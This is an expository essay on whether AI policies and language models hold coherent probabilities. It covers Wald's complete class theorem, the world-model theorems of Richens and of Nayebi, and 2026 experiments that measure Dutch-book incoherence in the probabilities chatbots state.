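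A model trained on such a reward has in effect faced bets at many different odds. But each bet was on a single answer, so the bets didn't test whether its confidence in one proposition fitted its confidence in another. Training a model only on correct answers doesn't even offer it a range of odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, make a related point about combining reports of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging them gives 0.55 and multiplying their odds gives about 0.63, but a test that scores only yes-or-no answers would give both methods the same mark.

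### Wald's complete class theorem

The floodgate controller outputs no numbers, so accuracy arguments don't apply to it. But it has a loss, and the statistician Abraham Wald studied policies judged by their losses alone. A policy's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. One policy dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it.

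*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states the theorem in two directions for finitely many states and finite losses. Every admissible policy minimises expected loss under some prior (a probability distribution over the states). Conversely, any policy that minimises expected loss under a prior giving every state a positive probability is admissible.

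Suppose a gate on a river dam opens to let floodwater through. An upstream gauge reads high with probability 0.8 before a flood and 0.3 otherwise. Missing a flood costs 10, and opening needlessly costs 1. A controller that reads only the gauge has four simple policies:

| Policy | Risk if a flood is coming | Risk if not | Best for prior flood probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 10 | 0 | below about 0.04 |
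| Open when the gauge reads high | 2 | 0.3 | about 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Always open | 0 | 1 | above about 0.26 |
| Open when the gauge reads low | 8 | 0.7 | none |

"Open when high" dominates "open when low" because its risk is lower in both states. If π is the prior probability of a flood, the expected loss of "open when high" is 2π + 0.3(1 − π), compared with 10π for never opening and 1 − π for always opening. "Open when high" is therefore the best policy when π is between 0.036 and 0.259.

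The theorem also has a geometric explanation. Each policy's two risks are the coordinates of a point. Choosing between policies at random produces all the points between them, so the available points form a convex region. The admissible policies lie on its lower-left edge. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole region on one side, and the line's slope gives the prior.

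This requires random mixtures of policies. Suppose a controller can only open always, open never, or follow a faulty gauge that reads high before 40% of floods and 50% of the time otherwise. Following the gauge has a risk of 6 if a flood is coming and 0.5 if not. Neither of the other policies dominates it, but no prior makes it the best of the three. If the controller could toss a fair coin to decide whether to open, its risks would be 5 and 0.5, which dominates following the gauge. A network may be unable to carry out every policy or mixture, so a policy that no available alternative dominates need not be optimal under any prior. Training may also fail to find the best policy the network can carry out.

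When there are infinitely many states, as with continuously varying water levels, some admissible policies do not minimise expected loss under any prior. Duanmu and Roy assume that the states form a compact set, such as all the levels between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that risks vary continuously. They prove that a policy then minimises expected loss under some prior if and only if no rival beats it by a fixed margin in every state. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) gives different conditions, including a convex loss and a compact set of decisions, and describes how Lucien Le Cam later relaxed some of them.

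The theorem also assumes that any two results can be compared. EJT objects that the theorem can't show that an agent must have complete and transitive preferences, because it assumes them. For a controller trained on a single numerical loss, the engineers have already supplied the comparisons. They had to decide how many stranded fish were as bad as one flooded street, even if they found the two hard to compare.

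The theorem provides a range of as-if credences. A controller that opens when the gauge reads high could have been trained in a simulator with floods in 5% of its runs or in 25%, because that policy minimises average loss in both. The range also depends on the losses assigned to errors, since different combinations of credence and utility can explain the same choice. If the loss from missing a flood were 100 instead of 10, the same policy would be best for prior flood probabilities between about 0.4% and 3.4%. The two ranges don't overlap, so an engineer who gets this loss wrong by a factor of ten will assign the controller the wrong credence.

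## What good task performance forces a policy to encode

Training discards policies that do badly, and so do the engineers who choose which systems to use. If incoherent credences made a policy do badly, this selection would tend to remove policies that have them, even if nobody offered those policies a bet. Writers on AI have argued for years about whether selection has this effect. Some recent theorems make the question more precise by showing how much a policy must have learned to do well on a given range of tasks.

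### Would selection remove incoherence?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that good task performance would largely force a policy to encode coherent credences. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, gives his premise that every violation of the probability axioms corresponds to some wasteful way of behaving. Strong and general optimisation should then remove any waste that can be found with little computation.

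Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it takes too much computation. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent might give A a probability of 0.3 and then, when asked about "A and B", see how the proof could go and answer 0.6, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. He claims only that people won't be able to predict large violations. If a person can foresee a violation with little effort, the agent could have found and removed it too.

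He allows for a possible exception when incoherence does the agent no harm and so isn't worth even a little computing power to remove. This exception could be very large for systems that never bet. A chatbot that assigns a probability of 0.7 to both rain and no rain loses nothing unless someone acts on both numbers.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the weaker claim that there is an incentive to be coherent. An agent may notice and correct its own incoherence, its makers may select against incoherence, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. She thinks the incentive acts on an agent's internal beliefs and preferences as well as its outward behaviour. If two couples are sitting in parked cars, one content to stay and the other arguing about where to go, the second car will probably drive off once the couple agree. Similarly, a network with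 conflicting internal estimates might be under pressure to change even if its behaviour fits a coherent description.

But someone or something has to notice the conflict. Training grades outputs, so it doesn't tend to remove a conflict that never affects them. Grace also says that we don't know how strong the incentive is, and that it evidently hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

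EJT objects that no theorem supports the usual version of the argument. That version relies on the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will, in at least one situation, pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards than an available alternative. The Dutch book theorem does link incoherence to certain loss, but it constrains only credences, not preferences. The objection therefore does little to weaken the argument about credences.

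A commenter on EJT's post pointed out that a very powerful AI might be irrational only about something that never comes up. EJT replied that "the relevant situations may not arise" is a different objection from the one in the post. For credences that are never tested by betting, the commenter's objection is more important than the post's.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) also examines the argument about expected utility and concludes that it fails. Harris's *Summary* breaks the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. A floodgate controller that isn't coherent still avoids exploitation, because nobody can offer it a trade.

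### How either-or goals reveal a probability

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something weaker than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that even a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a model by the theorem's standard. They prove a stronger result about policies that can pursue many different goals.

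A maintenance robot looks after an old pump at a dam. Each time the robot presses the starter, the pump starts with a fixed probability p, and the robot can switch it off and try again. An engineer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise a red flag and then have the pump start at most k times in N tries, or raise a blue flag and then have the pump start more than k times in N tries. The robot can't affect how often the pump starts, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and the flag shows which one it chose.

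If N is 10 and p is 0.3, the probability of at most 2 starts is 0.38, and the probability of at most 3 is 0.65. The best policy therefore raises the blue flag when k is 2 or less and the red flag when k is 3 or more. If the engineer varies k and sees this switch, she can infer that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, the range in which 3 is the median number of starts. With 100 tries instead of 10, she could narrow p to a range about 0.01 wide.

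Real policies make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the policy's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot may sometimes choose the less likely alternative, but only if it is at least 80% as likely as the other. The switch from blue to red can then happen slightly away from the median. The engineer estimates p by dividing the value of k at the switch by the number of tries, and the error of her estimate is at most

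√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The goal depth n is the number of steps in the goal. Each try takes two steps and the flag adds one, so a goal with N tries has n = 2N + 1. For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error is about 0.11 at n = 51 (25 tries) and 0.06 at n = 201 (100 tries).

The proof uses a general inequality that is often loose, so the true error can be much smaller than the bound. For example, with p = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.2 and 100 tries, the robot has to raise the blue flag for every k up to 48 and the red flag for every k from 51 up. The engineer's estimate is then within 0.01 of the true value.

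Even a policy that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if it meets the condition for long enough goals. Suppose it is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9). With 200 tries, the largest possible error for p = 0.5 is again 0.11.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to infer from good performance. If the pump started on only 1% of tries, the chance of no starts in 50 tries would be 0.61. The best policy would raise the red flag for every k, just as it would if the pump never started. Pump goals with 50 tries or fewer therefore don't force a policy to distinguish a probability of 1% from zero. This matters at a dam because the most damaging surges are rare.

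The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the policy can observe the current state, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on the failure rate. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

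### When only the next step counts

The method doesn't work for a policy that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its first action. Suppose the pump has two starters and the robot has one press to get it running. The robot only needs to know which starter works more often, so it will press the same one whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if a policy is optimal for every such goal, knowing the policy doesn't narrow down any of the environment's individual probabilities.

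For longer goals, the method recovers the true probabilities, since the policy couldn't perform so well without encoding them. Savage's theorem, by contrast, may assign beliefs even to a policy that acts purely at random, as Richens and colleagues note. But their result doesn't show that a policy uses the encoded probabilities to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

The method measures something closer to a credence if we assume instead that the robot has its own model of the world, accurate or not, and that its choices are nearly the best possible according to that model. The method then recovers the robot's model. This version requires only the robot's choices, not the ranking of all acts that Savage required, but it takes for granted that the robot has a model.

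The floodgate controller has one fixed task and takes no instructions, so the engineer can't give it pump goals or vary k. A chatbot takes instructions, but the theorem applies to it only if it would do well on long either-or goals, and its ordinary work doesn't test that.

### From the worst case to the average

A failure rate that holds for every goal is a lot to ask. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average, and he allows policies that choose at random. He reduces each task to a choice between two options with different chances of success. If a policy picks the worse option with probability w, then

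regret = w × (difference between the two chances) / (larger chance).

Suppose a policy chooses between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and its regret is the shortfall from the best achievable success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If its regret is at most 0.05, it picks the worse option at most 0.05 × 0.7 / 0.4, or about 9%, of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can pick the worse option every time with a regret of only about 0.04, so the same limit doesn't restrict its choices.

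This formula helps answer Grace's open question about how strong the pressure is. Selection pressure against a credence is strong when the credence leads to a clearly worse choice, and very weak when it only tips a close decision the wrong way.

Nayebi uses the formula to prove an average version of the pump result. To estimate p, the engineer adds up the robot's probabilities of raising the blue flag over all values of k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries. For p = 0.3 and 10 tries, the best policy raises the blue flag for three values of k, so the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25. Nayebi's bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the number of tries grows and another that is proportional to the average regret. The second part doesn't shrink with more tries, because a policy can have low average regret and still be badly wrong about a few of the probabilities.

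### What a policy has to remember

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when a policy can't see everything that matters, as when a robot sees the water at the gate but not the storm out at sea. Nayebi's approach also covers such cases. He defines a test as a sequence of actions and a set of observations that would count as success. The policy reports whether the test will succeed and is judged only on whether the report is right.

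Low average regret limits how often the policy can give the less likely answer, except on tests whose probability of success is close to 0.5. Suppose average regret is 0.01, and half of the tests have a probability of success of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. On those tests, the policy gives the less likely answer at most 3.5% of the time.

Good task performance can force a policy to have a memory. Suppose a river gauge gives the same reading on two evenings, but the river has been rising on the first and falling on the second. The probability of a flood is 0.8 on the first evening and 0.2 on the second. A policy that uses only the latest reading must treat both evenings alike, so its regret averages 0.375 over the two, however often it predicts a flood. If a tenth of all test cases are like this, its overall average regret is at least 0.0375. A policy with lower average regret must retain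 some information about the river's recent levels.

Two memory states would be enough, one that leads to the report "flood" and one that leads to "no flood", so the policy doesn't have to store a probability. Nayebi also shows that policies with vanishing regret and no superfluous memory must group past observations in the same way, but the labels for the groups can be arbitrary. Finding out whether real networks arrange their memories like probability distributions requires experiments on their internal states.

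### Are these goals bets under another name?

Yes-or-no reports don't determine probabilities. One of Nayebi's examples is like a sealed lamp that will always show green or always show red once it is switched on. The best answer to "Will it show green?" is yes whether the probability of green is 0.6 or 0.9. No other yes-or-no question about the lamp separates the two cases, so even a perfect policy's answers fit both. The answers of a chatbot rewarded only for being correct have the same limitation.

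One can estimate the probability of green from the policy's choices by letting it choose between winning if the lamp shows green and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If green has a probability of 0.7, the best policy chooses green over the seven lotteries with lower chances, which gives an estimate of 7/10.

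Nayebi proves that with K lotteries, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and zero regret, the limit is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit on the typical error to 0.15. With only one lottery, that limit is 0.5 even at zero regret, so the policy's choice indicates little more than whether the probability is above or below a half.

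These tasks are effectively bets, and Nayebi calls them "betting goals". Savage used much the same comparison to derive probabilities from choices between an uncertain event and a set of coin tosses. The pump goals are bets too, since the robot commits to one side and succeeds only if that side is right. But no opponent is looking for conflicting prices. Each choice succeeds or fails on its own, so both kinds of task are closer to scored forecasts than to a Dutch book. A policy does badly when it is wrong about the pump or the lamp, whether or not its estimates contradict each other.

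The theorems therefore show that broad competence under uncertainty includes being good at many bets, but not that a policy's credences will be coherent if nothing like a bet could test them. A policy doesn't have to practise those bets in training. A robot trained on other tasks might do well on the pump goals the first time it was given them, and the theorem would then apply to it. Similarly, the trading model keeps its betting dispositions while it summarises the news.

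This conclusion covers only the distinctions a policy must make to perform well. Nayebi writes that no representation theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". The floodgate controller, for example, only has to distinguish surge probabilities above 0.1 from those below it, because above 0.1 closing the gate does less expected harm than leaving it open. It could treat probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 the same way and still perform perfectly.

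### Coherence inherited from accuracy

These theorems limit incoherence only indirectly. True probabilities are coherent, so a set of estimates close to them is also close to coherent.

The arbitrage profit makes this exact, since it equals the largest gap between a set of estimates and the nearest coherent set. (*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* credits De Bona and Finger with an earlier proof, in 2015, that distance-based and Dutch-book measures of incoherence coincide.) If every estimate is within e of the true probability, the arbitrage profit is at most e, because the true probabilities are coherent and the nearest coherent set can't be further away than they are.

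For example, suppose that pressing the pump's starter has three equally likely results: the pump runs, it stalls, or it blows a fuse. In 10 tries, the median count for each result is 3. An engineer watching a perfect policy would estimate each probability at 3/10, and her estimates would add up to only 0.9. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each result for a total of 0.3 and collect 0.333 whatever happened. The profit of 0.033 equals the difference between each estimate and 1/3.

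Here the incoherence comes from the engineer's method. The robot's choices are consistent with any probabilities between 0.26 and 0.36, including the true ones. With 100 tries, her estimates would be 0.33 each, and the guaranteed profit would fall to 0.003. If the robot had a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound for 100 tries would still keep the arbitrage profit below 0.06.

Incoherence also implies inaccuracy. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of outcomes and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.011 per unit staked. Whatever the true probabilities were, at least one of the model's three numbers must have been wrong by at least 0.011. The arbitrage profit therefore gives a minimum for the largest error before anyone knows the outcome. The error could be much larger,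 since even coherent estimates can be far from the truth.

If coherence comes from accuracy in this way, it should weaken wherever accuracy does, as it did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

Good task performance implies nothing about a policy's credences in events that the tasks never test. Suppose training has made a chatbot's estimates exactly right for a low sea (0.5), a raised sea (0.4) and a storm surge (0.1), but its estimate for "raised or surge", which no task ever depended on, is 0.9. A bettor could sell the chatbot half a ticket on "low" and half a ticket on "raised or surge" for a total of 0.7 and pay out 0.5 in every case, for a guaranteed profit of 0.2. This is the kind of harmless incoherence that Yudkowsky's argument allows. It doesn't affect performance in training and starts to matter only if someone uses the fourth estimate.

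### Predicting behaviour in new environments

Doing well on new goals in a familiar environment takes less knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together. The probabilities needed to plan for any goal can be the same whether the first variable causes the second or the reverse. But the direction of causation matters if someone interferes with one of the variables.

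Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict an AI's decisions after such a change. To help the observer, they assume that the AI has a causal model of the world, chooses whatever is best according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

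In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't tell them apart. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a single level. Before the change, only two of the five types had that level. The data therefore don't show how the other three types would respond, and two causal models can agree about everything observed while disagreeing about what happens next:

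| Situation | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. Until then, the two AIs would behave identically. Both models are coherent and perfectly accurate about the original patients, so the observer can't use coherence or past accuracy to tell them apart.

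The observations narrow the possibilities. Without any data, the advantage the AI sees in treatment 1, measured as a difference in success rates, could be anything from −1 to 1. With the data, it must be between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI's predictions about the original patients could be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88 in one calculation by Bellot and colleagues.

An observer who has watched the AI in several environments can narrow the range further. She may even be able to rule out a decision, particularly if the new condition was already common among the original patients. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not what, its past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

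## Experiments on the probabilities models state

If good performance makes estimates coherent only where tasks test them, language models should sometimes contradict themselves on related questions that nobody scored. Researchers look for such contradictions by asking a model for probabilities and calculating bets that would exploit any contradiction. They never place the bets and don't have to wait for the outcomes. Because the method relies on asking the model for probabilities, it works on chatbots but not on the floodgate controller.

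Andrews reports that in 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic incoherence in several families of language models. Those models are long out of date, and the experiments described here are from 2026.

### Fourteen questions about one day's return

Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked about a later day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a new session with no record of the others, as if it came from a different user. The basic test covered 100 stock-days and 15 models. Including variations on this test, they collected 365,100 answers.

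The forecast described earlier was especially incoherent, with probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, sell the model a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722, and keep the difference of 0.0111 whatever the stock did.

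The most coherent of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199, about a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, partly because daily returns are hard to predict and partly because the Brier penalty for incoherence grows only with the square of the distance from coherence. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 to everything.

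The more coherent models were still usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That fits the idea that models' coherence comes from their accuracy, though results from 15 models on one kind of question can't show whether accuracy causes coherence or the reverse.

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on questions with more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and then added questions about both together, the profit rose by a further 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Adding events can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically connected. The more closely connected sets allowed about 0.001 more profit for two stocks and 0.002 more for two days.

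Irrelevant remarks had larger effects. The largest came from notes in which the user said that their gut put the probability around 70% or that they felt really optimistic. These notes could increase incoherence tenfold. Even if a user's optimism is evidence about a stock, it should move all 14 answers together. A mention of the user's morning coffee also made the forecasts less coherent. Randomness explains little of this incoherence, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions of the basic test.

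Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Researchers can measure the incoherence of these forecasts now, years before anyone can score them against actual returns.

### One event under two descriptions

The simplest contradiction is to give one event two probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it gave 3%. When they asked in a separate chat whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it gave 10%. Gemma 4 31B gave the first wording the higher probability, 20% compared with 10% for the second.

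Filbry and colleagues put 30 scenarios to three models. Ten scenarios compared two descriptions of one event, ten compared an event with its negation, and ten used a series of thresholds. In one threshold scenario, Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%, even though controlling 75% entails controlling 70%. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios.

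These rates probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and used a setting that makes answers partly random, so even repeating a question word for word might sometimes have produced a "violation". One of their ten pairs also isn't quite equivalent. It asks whether courts will "block" some postal voting restrictions and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

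When the related questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect when they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, which removed nearly all of its incoherence.

### One agent or many sessions?

Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent common representation to draw on across chats. The same-chat results support the first claim. A model that has just written 0.35 for an event can subtract that number from 1 and write 0.65 for its negation, even if it had no coherent credences before anyone asked.

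The interpretation of the separate-chat results depends on whether the sessions belong to one agent. The probability axioms apply to one agent's credences at one time, and nobody thinks two people are irrational because their forecasts disagree. Andrews's advice to test coherence within a fixed role partly addresses this worry, and both studies followed it by telling the model in every session that it was a forecaster. But the sessions share only the network's parameters and the instructions, not a memory.

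*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a reason to expect even a perfect predictor of text to give different probabilities in different sessions. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose also that 80% of those who assert it write formally and 80% of those who deny it write casually. A network that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 in a casual session and sell it at 0.8 in a formal one. More training on the same text would not help, because the network's predictions are already correct. If this is a fault, the reason is that a writer's style was evidence about the claim in the training data, but a user's style is not.

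The paper also compares answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian with answers to a true-or-false question in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two differed enough on 13% of propositions to guarantee a profit of more than 0.25 per unit staked. The differences were largest on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, and there were almost none on capital cities. This pattern could come from the mixture of authors or from gaps in what the model learned.

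So incoherence across sessions is good evidence that the probabilities a model states don't all come from a single distribution. It is weaker evidence that the model contradicts itself at any one moment. Either way, a firm that combines answers from many sessions will end up with incoherent probabilities.

None of these tests shows that the probability a model states guides what the model does. Software that compares the stated probability with a threshold does act on it. But a chatbot that gives a 40% chance of rain and then recommends an umbrella may not have used the 40% to choose that recommendation.

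### A model built to return probabilities

Perhaps models would be more coherent if developers trained them to give probabilities as their main output. TypeSafe's Jev is a "typed-decision model", which answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared it with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 160 items. Most items were pairs of sentences in which the first might entail the second, contradict it or leave it open. The rest were medical research questions whose answer was yes, no or inconclusive.

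The researchers asked whether each of the three possible labels applied and, separately, whether it did not. Coherent probabilities for the two questions add up to 1. They took Qwen's probabilities both from its output probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first token and from the numbers it stated.

| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | "No" to both, out of 480 pairs |
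|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

The arbitrage profit on a pair is half its distance from 1, so Jev's average profit was about 0.03. Its answers varied slightly between repeated requests, but that variation would account for a distance of only 0.013.

Jev did worse when there were more than two possibilities. It gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When Li and colleagues asked the same thing as a single multiple-choice question, the three probabilities always added up to 1 because the format guaranteed it, as it does for a language model's next-token probabilities. The probabilities in the two formats differed by 0.09 on average, so the guarantee in one format didn't carry over to the other.

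Jev also remained just as incoherent when it received all ten questions about an item in one request, whereas the chat models' incoherence changed. Jev's answers apparently don't depend on one another. Its developer warns users that answers to questions asked separately may not satisfy these rules.

Qwen's first-token probabilities implied rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, while its stated numbers tended to imply accepting both. Because these errors are in opposite directions, at most one of the two sets of numbers can measure the incoherence of Qwen's credences.

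Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran a similar check on 16 models, asking separately for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios. For 14 models, the two percentages added up to more than 100 on average, by between 4 and 17 points. For two Anthropic models, they fell short by 5 and 8 points. The total measures incoherence, but Cho and Koshiyama's label of "optimistic" for a total above 100 is doubtful, because overestimating failure raises the total just as much as overestimating success. In a control test where the scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the two answers added up to exactly 100.

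### Reasoning through a hidden cause

More complex judgements give more opportunities for incoherence. The law of total probability says that if exactly one of several possibilities z is true, then

P(X) = the sum, over every z, of P(z) × P(X given z).

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven current models state coherent probabilities. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's track record. The correct probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

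Potash gave each model 1,590 prompts, asking for each of these probabilities in a separate call, and compared the direct answer for X with the one calculated from the parts. The two answers differed on average by 1.5 percentage points (0.08 in log-odds) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points (0.12) for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap in log-odds, at 0.37. The models did almost perfectly on the simpler problems that stated every number. They had the most trouble when a claim had several linked parts and the problem used phrases such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers.

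Some of these gaps came from unstable answers. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings, to separate the gaps that vary with wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. For GLM most of it was instability, which averaging over several wordings would reduce. Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28, against 0.11 for GLM. (The persistent figure gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average.)

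In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But you can't tell from a gap which answer is wrong. The calculated answer was closer to the truth on only 39% to 49% of the questions, depending on the model. Answers were no more coherent when a question's wording led a model to reason for longer.

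### Dutch books over time

Potash's test is closely related to a kind of Dutch book that exploits a mismatch between an agent's current probabilities and the ones it expects to have later. This kind of Dutch book works even if the agent's probabilities are consistent at every moment. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such an agent can lose.

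Suppose the forecaster at the dam gives a surge tomorrow night a probability of 0.5. In the morning a gauge will read high or low, and she thinks the two equally likely. She will then give the surge 0.5 if the gauge reads high and 0.1 if it reads low. On average she expects to say 0.3, which doesn't match the 0.5 she says today. She has £60, and a bookmaker who knows her habits makes three trades with her, each at a price she considers fair:

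- today he sells her a ticket that pays £50 if there is a surge, for £25;
- today he also pays her £15 for a promise to give him, in the morning, £50 times her new probability of a surge;
- in the morning he buys from her a ticket that pays £50 if there is a surge, at her new price.

After the first two trades she has £50. In the morning the promise costs her £25 or £5, and she sells the ticket for the same amount. If the surge comes, the payout on the ticket she holds covers what she owes on the one she sold. She ends with £50 whatever the gauge reads and whether or not the surge comes, so she has lost a sixth of her money.

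The general formula uses the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Here D is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the agent must always hold enough money to cover what she might owe, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of her wealth, or 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of fair trades can guarantee a larger loss. The sure loss is zero exactly when today's prediction equals the average of the later ones.

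A chatbot with fixed parameters can update only by reading new text. Potash asks the model what it would say if it learned that a source was careful, which is close to asking for its later predictions. If its answers match what it would really say, a gap of 1.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question would allow a sure loss of about 1.5% of the agent's wealth.

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, never has such a gap. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a problem about four invented proteins and all the formulas needed to solve it. After one measurement, the correct probability for the most likely protein was 0.967. Gemma answered 0.643 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.967 with it. On a problem with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run and gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein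 whose correct probability was about 0.26. When it could run code, it answered 0.266.

Reason and colleagues warn against equating accuracy with coherence. Their own experiments used statistical models and networks that predict from tables of data. Some version of TabPFN, one of these networks, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate method that approximates Bayes' rule. The strong correlation between accuracy and coherence among chat models forecasting stock returns may therefore not hold for other systems.

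They also found that incoherence can change decisions when nobody is betting. They used eight approximate models to choose which data to collect next, with two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. The formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The harm from a disagreement depended mainly on how inaccurate the model was and was unrelated to how incoherent it was.

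### Training for coherence

Ordinary training after the initial text-prediction stage has no consistent effect on coherence. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 chat models with their versions from before that training, adding up the probabilities each model gave to success and failure, which should total 100%. The later training lowered the total by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. This moved some models closer to 100% and others further away. Qwen3-14B went from 116% to almost exactly 100%, while Qwen3-4B went from 100% to about 85%.

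Rewarding accurate forecasts seems to work better. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and that arbitrage violations fell even though the reward did not include consistency. Damani and colleagues saw a similar by-product when they added a Brier penalty. Andrews also cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who used a self-consistency penalty to reduce the mismatch between a model's present and later predictions.

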